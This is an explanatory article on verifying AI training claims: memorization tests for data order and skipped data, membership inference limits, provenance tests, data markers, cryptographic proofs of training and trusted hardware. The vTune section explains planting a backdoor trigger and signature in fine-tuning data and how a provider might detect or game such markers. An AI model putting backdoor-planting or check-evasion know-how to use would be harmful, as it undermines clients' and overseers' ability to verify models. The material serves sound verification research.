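The jump for a single document is noisy, so the client has to look at many documents. To check the claimed data order, it estimates the median jump from a random sample of all the training data, then counts how many documents from the segment have a larger jump. If the checkpoint had no special connection with the segment, each document would have a 1/2 chance of exceeding the median, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 would do so is about 4 in 100,000.

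### Estimating how much data the trainer skipped

A trainer may claim to have used a whole segment but skip part of it to save money. To put an upper limit on the skipped share, the client

1. computes the jumps for a sample of validation data and finds a low cut-off, for example the value that 10% of them fall below;
2. computes the jumps for a random sample of the segment's declared documents and finds what share of them fall below the same cut-off;
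3. divides the second share by the first.

Choi and colleagues call each share the FBQ, for "fraction below quantile", and the result λ:

λ = FBQ(segment) / FBQ(validation)

Skipped documents should behave like validation data, because the model trained on neither. If the trainer skipped 3,000 of a segment's 10,000 documents, about 10% of those, or 300, should fall below the cut-off. Those 300 alone make up 3% of the segment, and any documents the trainer did use that fall below the cut-off would add to that share. So if the client finds 3% of the segment below the cut-off, λ is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, and the trainer skipped at most about 30% of the segment.

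In general, if the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment,

FBQ(segment) = (1 − κ) · FBQ(used documents) + κ · FBQ(validation) ≥ κ · FBQ(validation)

and dividing by FBQ(validation) gives κ ≤ λ. The true share is usually lower, because some of the used documents also fall below the cut-off. If 1% of them did in this example, the trainer would have skipped about 22%. A high λ is therefore a reason to re-run the segment, not proof of cheating.

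The limit also depends on the skipped documents resembling the validation data. If the trainer mostly skipped documents that had near-copies elsewhere in the segment, the model would do well on them without training on them, and λ would be too low.

### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried the tests in their GPT-2 experiment and on Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. They used the versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

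In the GPT-2 run, average memorization of a segment peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment. The pattern disappeared when the data was assigned to segments in a different random order. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the model with 1 billion weights, it was visible in a sample of 0.1% of the data, but in the model with 70 million, it had become faint by the end of training, when the step size was small. For the same reason, λ gave a useful limit for every model except the smallest.

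| What the transcript falsely claimed | Share of data tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single continuous run, when it joined parts of two runs | 100% | Caught: memorization of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join |
| Checkpoints from real training, when they were blends of two real checkpoints | 1% | Caught: the usual peak was missing |
| Training on a whole segment, when the trainer had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of it | 1% | Caught: λ was higher than for honest segments |
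| Training on the declared data only, when the trainer had added more | 1% | Missed |

With a 1% sample, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the training run. For each segment, the client measures four sets of losses: two on the segment's sample, at different checkpoints, and one each on samples of validation data and other training data. Each set covers 1% as much data as the segment, and measuring losses takes a third as much computation as training on the same data. The client can therefore test every segment, though it has enough computing power to re-run only a few.

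The tests cover only declared documents, so they miss undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* confirmed this weakness in a comparison with its own method. The tests do make it harder for a trainer to hide undeclared data by dropping declared data to make room for it, because doing so raises λ.

All these experiments used language models trained on each document once or a few times. Choi and colleagues expect the tests may need changes for image models, which often train on a smaller dataset many times.

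### Why a low loss does not prove that a record was used

An illustrator or a patient usually has no checkpoints and can only query the finished model. With a record and the model's predictions, they can try to determine whether the record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. A simple version checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that membership inference could work against models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, including in tests with hospital discharge records.

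But a checker also needs to know how low the model's loss on a record would have been if the trainer had left that record out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody outside the company can find this out for a large commercial model, because it would take the full training set and another training run. Without this information, nobody knows the test's false-positive rate, which is the probability that it flags a record the trainer didn't use. A judge would need that rate to know how much the evidence is worth.

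Researchers have tried to estimate it by testing other texts that the trainer could not have used, but each kind of comparison has problems:

- Articles published after the training data was collected mention new people and events, so the model may find them harder for that reason alone.
- Articles from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike. But the trainer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case it used neither group.
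- Unpublished drafts of an article may be less polished than the final version, and only the published version can influence other texts on the web.

Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate the last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the trainer had used the books.

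Membership tests also produce false positives, often flagging unused records that resemble ones in the training data (Rezaei and Liu, 2022, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*). Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a memorized group of records but not reliably which of those records the trainer used. An accused trainer could cite these errors in court. It could also forge a log that omits the disputed record, like those of Kong and colleagues, unless it had to fix the data order in advance, which would prevent it from choosing substitute batches.

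The objection is persuasive for a record that someone picks after the fact. It is weaker against the λ test, because the comparison group can be a random part of the trainer's own dataset. Randomness can also solve the problem for clients who have only the finished model, if the data is put in random order or its owner adds random markers to it before training.

### Using the random order of the data

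Trainers normally shuffle their data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the shuffle to test whether a model comes from a particular training run. A palimpsest is a parchment with traces of older writing under the new. In a similar way, all the training data leave traces in a model, but later data leave stronger ones. The tester, who has to know the training order,

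1. draws a random sample of training passages and notes each one's position in the order;
2. gets the probability that the model assigns to each passage, and preferably divides it by the probability from an unrelated model, since some passages are easier to predict than others;
3. calculates the rank correlation between these values and the positions;
4. compares it with the correlations for random reorderings of the same positions.

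If the model has no connection with the run, the true order is like any other random order, so the chance that it gives a higher correlation than all of 999 random reorderings is 1 in 1,000. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no connection. It is exact whatever the data contain, so the tester doesn't need comparable texts that the trainer left out. In practice, the tester uses a formula instead of the reorderings, and it can give much smaller p-values.

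The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for models based on Pythia and 5 million for those based on OLMo, another open family. They tested more than 40 models of 1 to 12 billion weights that others had fine-tuned from these families. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In three of the six, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting its original training data.

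The test also found an error in a real training claim. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The error was presumably honest, but it could have affected researchers' results, because they often use this model to study how training works.

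Sometimes the tester has only text that a model may have written. One method counts how many short phrases in the text also appear in each training batch and checks whether later batches have more matches. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with twice as many, so a few social media posts are far too little text for this method. Another method repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the copies. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight model and 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 0.0014. But few testers could afford to repeat even 1% of a large training run.

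Kuditipudi and colleagues considered a developer who suspects someone else of using its model and can trust its own records. A client checking a trainer's claim has to get the order of the training data from the party it distrusts. If the trainer could choose the order after training, it could pick one that fits the finished model, making the p-value meaningless. Deriving the order from the data largely prevents this, but the scheme of Choi and colleagues still lets the trainer choose among 4.3 billion seeds. By trying them all, the trainer could expect to find an order with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by chance. The client should therefore require a far smaller value, such as 10⁻²⁰, which may take more queries.

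A match shows that the model comes from a run that used these data in this order, but the trainer may have used other data too. Trainers may also refuse to reveal their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Adding random markers to the data

Data owners can supply the randomness themselves. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that a news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code, where a web crawler would collect it but readers would not see it. The site can later measure a model's loss on the published number and on the other numbers it could have drawn. If the choice of number had no influence on the model, the published number is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that its loss is among the k lowest out of N possible numbers is at most k/N. If the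 site claims that the trainer used the article only when the published number's loss is in the lowest 1%, the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

This test works only if the owner added the marker before the trainer collected the data and the marker did not influence other pages the trainer might have used. For text without markers, Zhang, Das and colleagues accept stronger evidence, such as a model reproducing a long passage word for word.

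A company that pays for fine-tuning can easily add markers, because it supplies the data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, propose a method called vTune, in which the client plants a harmless backdoor of its own. The client

1. uses a language model to generate a random trigger phrase and a random signature phrase;
2. copies some of its examples, adding the trigger to the end of each question and the signature to the start of each answer;
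3. mixes these markers into the data, where they make up about 0.5% of the total;
4. after fine-tuning, sends the model about ten of the marked questions and checks whether the answers start with the signature.

Zhang, Pal and colleagues tested vTune on seven datasets, using models with 2 to 13 billion weights, and got p-values below 10⁻³³ on all of them. These values depend on an estimate of how easily a provider could guess the signature, not a proven limit, but the estimate could be far off and the result would still hold. The markers had little effect on the models' performance. The method also worked through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, where the client never sees the weights, and both models tested there produced the signature every time.

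The test is much better at showing that a provider used some of the data than that it used all of it. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that if 10,000 examples include 50 markers, and half of the markers must work, a provider would have to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. But their calculation assumes that the model has to learn each marker separately. All the markers share one trigger and one signature, and in the researchers' experiments five markers were enough to teach a model the response. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the data would include about five markers, and might well pass. A client could make partial training harder to hide by using a different trigger and signature for each part of the dataset.

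A provider that found the markers could train on them alone. GPT-4o found them in only one of 11 tests, but this 2024 model is far weaker than current ones. In two of the datasets, a search for frequently repeated ten-word phrases found part of the signature within 0.5% of the examples. Zhang, Pal and colleagues consider such searches unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the phrase is, but the provider could try several lengths.

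A failed test does not prove that the provider cheated, because honest fine-tuning sometimes doesn't teach the response well. One model fine-tuned on Japanese news summaries gave the signature for only 36% of the markers. The client also can't tell from a pass how many times the provider went through the data, whether it updated all the weights or only a small set of added ones, or whether it trained on anything else.

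## Proving the training run without re-running it

A cryptographic proof of training covers every step of the run, so it closes the gaps left by spot checks and memorization tests. The client doesn't have to repeat any of the steps, and the trainer can keep its data and weights secret. But the trainer has to do far more work. For large language models, proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

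### The sum-check protocol

Many of these proofs rely on sum-check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a client check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer claims that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6 add up to 9. It first writes the list as a polynomial:

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y

This gives 0, 1, 2 and 6 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both parties work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. With this arithmetic, the numbers from 0 to 96 form a finite field, where every calculation is exact.

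1. The trainer adds up g(X, 0) and g(X, 1), leaving X open, and sends the result, 7X + 1. The client puts in 0 and 1 for X, gets 1 and 8, and checks that they add up to 9.
2. The client draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and puts it into 7X + 1 to get 36. The trainer now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The trainer sends g(5, Y) = 10 + 16Y. The client puts in 0 and 1 for Y, gets 10 and 26, and checks that they add up to 36.
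4. The client draws another random number, say 7, and gets 10 + 16 · 7 = 122, which is 25 modulo 97. It then computes g(5, 7) from the formula for g, gets 25 again, and accepts.

Suppose the trainer claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 7X + 1, because 1 and 8 don't add up to 10, so it sends 8X + 1. When the client draws 5, this gives 41, but the true value is 36. The trainer now has to defend a second false claim, and sends 10 + 21Y, since 10 and 31 add up to 41. When the client draws 7, this gives 157, or 60 modulo 97. The client computes g(5, 7) = 25 and rejects the claim.

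A false claim goes undetected only if the client draws a number where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round, or 2/97 over the two rounds. In general, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots (Katz, *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*). A false sum over v variables therefore passes with probability at most vd/p, where p is the prime and d is the highest power of any variable. With 30 variables, d = 2 and a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than 3 in 10¹⁷.

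For four numbers, the protocol takes more work than adding them up. But each extra round doubles the length of the list the protocol can check, so a list of about a billion numbers (2³⁰) takes only 30 rounds. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains that the client needs the polynomial's value at only one random point, instead of having to add up its values at all 2³⁰ inputs.

### Working back through a circuit

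Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sum-check can verify a matrix product directly. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 how to extend it to a whole circuit, a computation laid out in layers of additions and multiplications. A small circuit might take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, compute 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 × 4 = 12 in the middle layer, and output 3 × 12 = 36. A claim about the 36 depends on the 3 and the 12, which depend on the inputs. The protocol reduces each layer to a single claim, so the client doesn't have to trace every value back to the inputs, which would take as much work as the original computation.

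Number the layers from the output (layer 0) back to the inputs, and let Vᵢ be the polynomial that encodes the values in layer i, as g encoded the list above. Then

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, u, v) · (Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in the next layer. The polynomial addᵢ describes the wiring: it is 1 if gate z adds the values of u and v, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication.

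1. The trainer states the output, which is a claim about V₀.
2. The two parties run sum-check on the formula. At the end, the client needs the values of V₁ at two random points.
3. The trainer states both values, and the client checks that they fit the result of the sum-check.
4. The client uses a fresh random number to combine the two values into one claim about V₁. The trainer has already stated them, so it can't choose errors that cancel out.
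5. They repeat this for each layer. When they reach the inputs, the client evaluates the last polynomial itself.

Jin's (2024) lecture slides state the theorem for a suitably regular circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs. The prover's running time is polynomial in S, while the verifier's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. The verifier always accepts an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/100. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* stresses that such systems are proofs rather than arguments, meaning that the limit on false claims holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

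The client's work grows with the depth of the circuit but barely with its width. Training requires a deep circuit because each step needs the result of the one before, so a circuit for a run of 18,000 steps is 18,000 times as deep as a circuit for one step. The client would also have to read the whole dataset, which is part of the circuit's input. Practical systems therefore prove the steps separately and use commitments in place of the inputs.

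Neural networks also contain functions that are hard to build from additions and multiplications, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, called a lookup. The trainer and the checker agree on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

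### Hiding the data and joining the steps

ZKProof (2020) notes that sum-check alone is not zero-knowledge. In the example, the message 7X + 1 reveals that the last two numbers on the list add up to 8. The client also has to know g for the final check.

A polynomial commitment solves the second problem. The trainer commits to the polynomial before the protocol starts. When the client asks for its value at the random point, the trainer sends the value and a short proof that it matches the commitment, without revealing the rest of the polynomial. The trainer can also hide the messages by masking them. Sharma does this by adding a random polynomial whose values add up to zero, so the total stays the same. The protocol is an argument because it relies on commitments.

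The trainer now has a separate proof for each step and must show that the steps form one run. Each proof refers to a commitment to the weights before the step and another to the weights after it. The commitment to the weights after one step must match the commitment to the weights before the next. The client could check the proofs one by one, but the work would grow with the length of the run. Sharma's proofs for logistic regression need about 80 kilobytes and half a second of checking per step, so 18,000 steps would need 1.4 gigabytes and two and a half hours.

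Recursive composition removes this burden. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that it did the check correctly. The proof for step 2 then shows both that the trainer carried out step 2 and that the client would have accepted the proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 covers the check of step 2's proof, and so on. The client checks only the last proof, which is no larger for a million steps than for ten.

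### What the trainer proves

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define the claim for XGBoost, a popular method for learning from tables. Everyone can see two commitments, one to the model (C_M) and one to the data (C_D). The trainer proves that it knows a model M, a dataset D and two random strings r and ρ that satisfy

C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = Train(D)

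Here Com is the commitment function, which uses the random strings to hide the contents, and Train is the agreed training algorithm. The soundness requirement is slightly stronger than usual, because a trainer that produces a valid proof must know such a dataset and model, not just that they exist.

This relation must hold exactly. If the trainer used 250 poisoned documents in a single step, anywhere in the run, and left them out of D, then M would no longer equal Train(D) and the proof would fail, unless both datasets happened to give the same weights. For a neural network, Train also has to fix the starting weights, the data order and the settings, to rule out the ambiguity in the one-number example. The proof does not establish whether the committed data are authentic.

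### Systems and their costs

According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), early protocols, such as one that Garg and colleagues published in 2023, handled little more than logistic regression. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursive composition to prove the training of neural networks. Its test case was VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, trained in batches of 16. An early version took 22 minutes to prove each iteration, and a later one took about 15.

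| System | Model | Proving time per step | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Logistic regression with 23 features | Up to 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds for each step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, LoRA | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA | 2 to 4 minutes | 14% to 31% of the proving time |

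The final proof is about 1.4 megabytes for the early version of Kaizen and 4 to 6 megabytes for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The figures come from different machines and can't be compared directly. Xia and colleagues give no model size for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, so its lower proving time may not mean its method is faster than VeriLoRA's.

At 15 minutes per iteration, Kaizen would need about 188 days to prove 18,000 iterations, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. GPT-2 has 12 times as many weights as VGG-11. If the proving time grew in proportion, the proof would take more than six years, and even that estimate is probably too low because each GPT-2 step processed about 490,000 tokens, not 16 images. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The trainer could finish sooner by proving different steps on different machines, but the total work would be the same.

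Better engineering can make these proofs much faster, though. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that take less than a second per step for another network with 10 million weights, trained in batches of 64. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take under five hours. The system runs on GPUs and combines the proofs of different layers and steps without following their order in the training run. The two networks may need very different amounts of arithmetic per step, so the gap of almost a thousandfold may not all be due to the method. Still, Kaizen's figure is a poor guide to what other systems could achieve.

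LoRA is a natural starting point for large models, because the trainer can commit to the unchanged original weights once and reuse the commitment at every step. Even so, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days at VeriLoRA's slowest reported speed of 249 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. The proof needed at least 45 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than the 40-gigabyte version of their chip has.

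VeriLoRA doesn't save the client any computing. Proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and checking the proof takes at least 14% as long as proving, so a client with similar hardware could repeat the step more than a hundred times in the time it takes to check the proof. Sharma's proofs don't save computing either, because one step of logistic regression with 23 features takes almost no time. These systems are useful when the client is not allowed to see the data or the weights. A client that wants to save computing needs a system that combines all the steps into one short proof, like Kaizen.

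### Why proofs take so long

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs are slow to produce. GPUs are fastest with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while the numbers in a proof can have 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value and gradient as well as the weights. For a LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, this adds up to about 2.9 terabytes. The trainer has to process this data one layer at a time and commit to much of it.

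The main source of proving time differs between systems. When Xia and colleagues timed six systems, commitments and the proofs of their values took up less than 6% of the proving time in one system and more than half in another. A chip that speeds up only one type of operation may therefore help some systems and hardly affect others.

Choosing what to prove can matter as much as the hardware. An XGBoost model is a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. To build a tree, the trainer starts at the top and tries many ways to split the data at each branch. In Melissaris and colleagues' method, the trainer doesn't have to prove this search. It runs every record through the finished trees to see where it ends up, then works from the bottom of each tree to the top, proving that each split was the best one available. It can do this for all the trees at once.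 In tests on random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, the method was 3 to 6 times faster than an earlier system called Sparrow.

The final weights of a neural network don't show which gradient descent steps produced them, so a checker can't verify the training from the weights alone. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that if a system proves every training iteration, the trainer's work must grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so they look for a way to avoid proving each one. Liang and colleagues avoid proving the iterations by proving only how well the committed model does on text the auditor chooses, but this doesn't show what data the trainer used.

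### Exact proofs and approximate training

Sum-check needs exact arithmetic, but training on GPUs rounds at nearly every operation. Most systems therefore train with fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With two decimal places, for example, 0.37 is stored as 37. Melissaris and colleagues found that a fixed-point version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, fixed-point numbers and simplified functions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

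These losses are small, but the trainer has to deliver the fixed-point model. If it delivered a model trained in the usual way and proved a fixed-point version of the run, the weights would differ, and the proof would not apply to the model the client received.

Fixed-point proofs also give the trainer a new way to cheat, because numbers in a finite field wrap around. Suppose the trainer must prove that it divided 10 by 3 and rounded down. It states a quotient q and a remainder r below 3, and the client checks that 3q + r = 10. The correct answer is q = 3 and r = 1. But modulo 97, q = 35 and r = 2 also pass, because 3 · 35 + 2 = 107, which is 10 modulo 97. To prevent this, the trainer must also prove that q is small enough for 3q + r to stay below 97. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in the soundness of earlier proofs of training and inference, and warn that this kind of overflow could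 affect machine learning proofs in general.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, which Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2026, instead lets both parties use ordinary approximate arithmetic. In each round, the client accepts values that agree to within a tolerance δ. The client therefore learns only that the claimed sum is within some larger distance Δ of the true one.

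The difficulty is that a false polynomial no longer has to equal the true one at the client's random point. It only has to come close. In the false claim above, the polynomial 8X + 1 differed from the true one by X. If the client drew its random numbers from between 0 and 1 and happened to get 0.01, the error would shrink from 1 to 0.01. The trainer could hope for several such draws in a row. Bitan and colleagues prove that a claim with an error above Δ survives with probability at most

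vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where v and d are the number of variables and the highest power, as before, and |S| is the number of points the client can draw from. The constant c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers. The first term is the same as in ordinary sum-check, and the second comes from the trainer's chance to shrink its error.

The second term is small only if δ is much smaller than Δ, so both parties need high precision. For a sum of 2³⁰ products, Bitan and colleagues calculate that 111 extra bits are enough to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 1/2, and 227 are enough to reduce it to 2⁻³⁰. By comparison, an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision.

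These figures assume that the client takes part and draws the random numbers. A certificate that anyone can check needs much more precision. Under the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a dishonest trainer can try different messages in each round until the hash gives a number that shrinks the error enough. With 227 extra bits, Bitan and colleagues' bound still allows up to about 15% of these tries to succeed in each round, and they describe a strategy that comes close to that rate. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would solve this problem.

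Bitan and colleagues left whole circuits for later work, and Das and colleagues extended the method to them in November 2026. The main difficulty was combining two claims about a layer into one. The original protocol does this by moving to a new random point, where the error bounds may not hold. Das and colleagues instead keep the two existing points and multiply one of the claims by a random complex number of absolute value 1. All the points then stay on the unit circle, where the bounds hold. Given accurate values for all the gates, the trainer can compute its messages with about S log S operations for a circuit with S gates. A variant of the protocol is zero-knowledge.

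Neither paper reports an implementation, and several obstacles remain before anyone can use the method for training:

- **Precision.** The number of extra bits grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit, and the protocol is guaranteed to accept an honest trainer only if its result is extremely close to the exact one. Weights from 16-bit training would probably be too far off.
- **Long runs.** Rounding differences grow over a run, so the client would have to apply the protocol one step at a time, and the tolerances could again add up.
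- **Functions.** The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so the trainer would have to approximate ReLU and similar functions.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Another option, which takes much less computation, is to run the training inside a trusted execution environment, such as the secure enclave that Jin and colleagues used for their spot checks. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. It hashes the program it loads, prevents the rest of the machine from interfering, and signs a statement, called an attestation, that this program produced this output. The client can check the signature in a fraction of a second. The trainer's data and weights can stay secret, and the training doesn't need finite fields or fixed-point numbers.

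Such hardware can help settle disputes about which data the trainer used if the program hashes the starting weights and every batch it reads, and includes the hashes in the signed statement. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* argues that the hardware can't settle these disputes, which is true if the signed statement covers only the program. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a trusted computer can also show that data came from a particular website, but not that the data were correct.

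The client has to trust

- the manufacturer, which designed the chip and could misuse its keys;
- the isolation, which has to withstand a trainer that owns the machine and can open it up;
- the training program, which must do what the client thinks it does.

If the trainer extracted a key from a single chip, it could sign a statement about a training run that never happened. A cryptographic proof avoids this risk, because the client relies only on the mathematics and its own checking program. A company that pays for fine-tuning may reasonably accept the hardware risk, since it already relies on the same few manufacturers for its other computers. A government that wants to verify a rival's training runs probably won't, especially if the chips come from the rival's own industry.

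### A proposal for the largest models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that cryptographic proofs could work for the largest models within about 36 months. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Earlier researchers had estimated that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The proposal reduces the trainer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%, mainly by proving only random samples of the computation.

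1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the model's design and Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values for each layer at every step. A device that the auditor installs on the network records hashes of the messages between the servers, so that the trainer can't simply invent a run.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries from its intermediate values.
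4. The trainer repeats the step on its own GPUs, and proves in zero knowledge that those entries are correct and match the published roots.

The proofs cover the GPUs' actual floating-point operations. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and also check the rounding. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, which would be far too many for a whole run but is manageable for a sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the combined proof to be about 200 kilobytes. The trainer could also commit in advance to a limit on its total computing, and each proof would show that the run was still below it.

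An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries would almost certainly detect an error that affected 1% of all entries, but would have only a 37% chance of detecting one that affected one in 10,000. The auditor must also pick the right step to check, so a few hundred poisoned documents would again be hard to detect. The proposal is therefore a spot check that doesn't reveal the trainer's secrets, and its guarantee is much weaker than a proof covering every step would provide.

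The cost estimate is for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Most of the cost comes from making the GPUs give the same bits when they repeat a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. This is far less than the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B. However, OPEN-1B can be repeated on different kinds of hardware, while here the trainer repeats the step on its own machines. The estimate also leaves out a common way of dividing large models, where several GPUs share the work of each layer. Making that repeatable currently reduces the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this.

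Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest, according to the paper, is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method for computing gradients. The paper states that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million weights or more. Kaizen and zkDL had both demonstrated such proofs for 10 million weights, but with finite-field arithmetic, so the problem is open only for the floating-point arithmetic that the proposal needs. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest current models involve at least one of these, so even if the first version is finished on time, it might not apply to the training runs that regulators most want to check.

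## Checking the data against the claimed distribution

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the weights came from the committed dataset. Suppose a seller promised the hospital scans from a random sample of patients at twenty named hospitals, but left out the 5% of scans that were hardest to read. The seller can commit to the remaining 200,000 scans, train on them, and pass every check on the training run.

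The client needs samples to detect the omission. It can draw random records from the committed dataset to learn what the dataset contains, and use fresh cases from the world, such as the hospital's own patients, to learn what it should contain. Fresh cases are usually much scarcer, but records supplied by the trainer cannot replace them.

### Checking a proportion in the committed dataset

The simplest claims concern one number, such as the share of scans that come from women. The client picks random positions in the dataset, the trainer opens those records with Merkle proofs, and the client counts how many come from women. As in the buyer's accuracy check, about 740 records are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points.

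If an expert has to examine every record, 740 may be too many. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how a client can leave most of this work to the prover. They have the evaluation of models in mind, but their simplest protocol also works for counting records:

1. The client picks random positions in the dataset.
2. The trainer labels the records at those positions and sends the labels.
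3. The client labels a few of the records itself, chosen at random, and rejects if any label differs.

With 3,000 records, the share in the sample is within 2.5 points of the true share with 95% confidence. To shift the reported share by another 2.5 points, the trainer would have to falsify 2.5% of the labels, and 119 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. The client therefore labels 119 records instead of 740. In general, for a margin of g, the trainer labels about 1/g² records and the client about 1/g. Because experts sometimes disagree in good faith, Couteau and colleagues also give a version that tolerates an average disagreement of less than half the margin.

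When the cases come from the world, the client has less labelling to do but must still draw about 1/g² fresh cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this unless the share is close to 0% or 100%.

### Proportions in a dataset the client may not see

A trainer may refuse to reveal any records. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tested two ways for such a trainer to show that its dataset has a required share of some group, such as women.

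In one method, the client checks the share of women in the training data by examining the model's weights. It trains about 1,000 small models on its own data, with different shares of women, and then trains a classifier to recognise the required share from the first layer of weights. This worked well only for extreme shares. Duddu and colleagues tested it on models that predict income from census records, with the classifier set to accept 5% of false claims. The classifier accepted every honest trainer when the required share was 0% or 100%, but only 13% of honest trainers when it was 50%, even though any share from 40% to 60% was allowed.

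A dishonest trainer could also alter the first layer to fool the classifier, then retrain the other layers to restore the model's accuracy. Training the classifier on altered models made this much harder in most cases, but up to 35% of the altered models still passed for some shares.

The other method uses secure two-party computation, in which two servers compute a result from data that neither can see. The trainer splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each server. Together the servers count the women and train the model. The result is correct as long as the servers follow the protocol, and the data stay secret as long as the servers don't collude. The count takes little work, but the training took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication, for networks that would train in seconds on an ordinary machine.

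Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the methods. The client tries the classifier first, and a trainer that fails can ask for the cryptographic check. This saves a lot of computation when the required share is extreme, but 87% of honest trainers would still need the cryptographic check when the required share is 50%. Neither method shows whether the records are genuine, so a trainer could reach the required share by changing the sex recorded for some patients.

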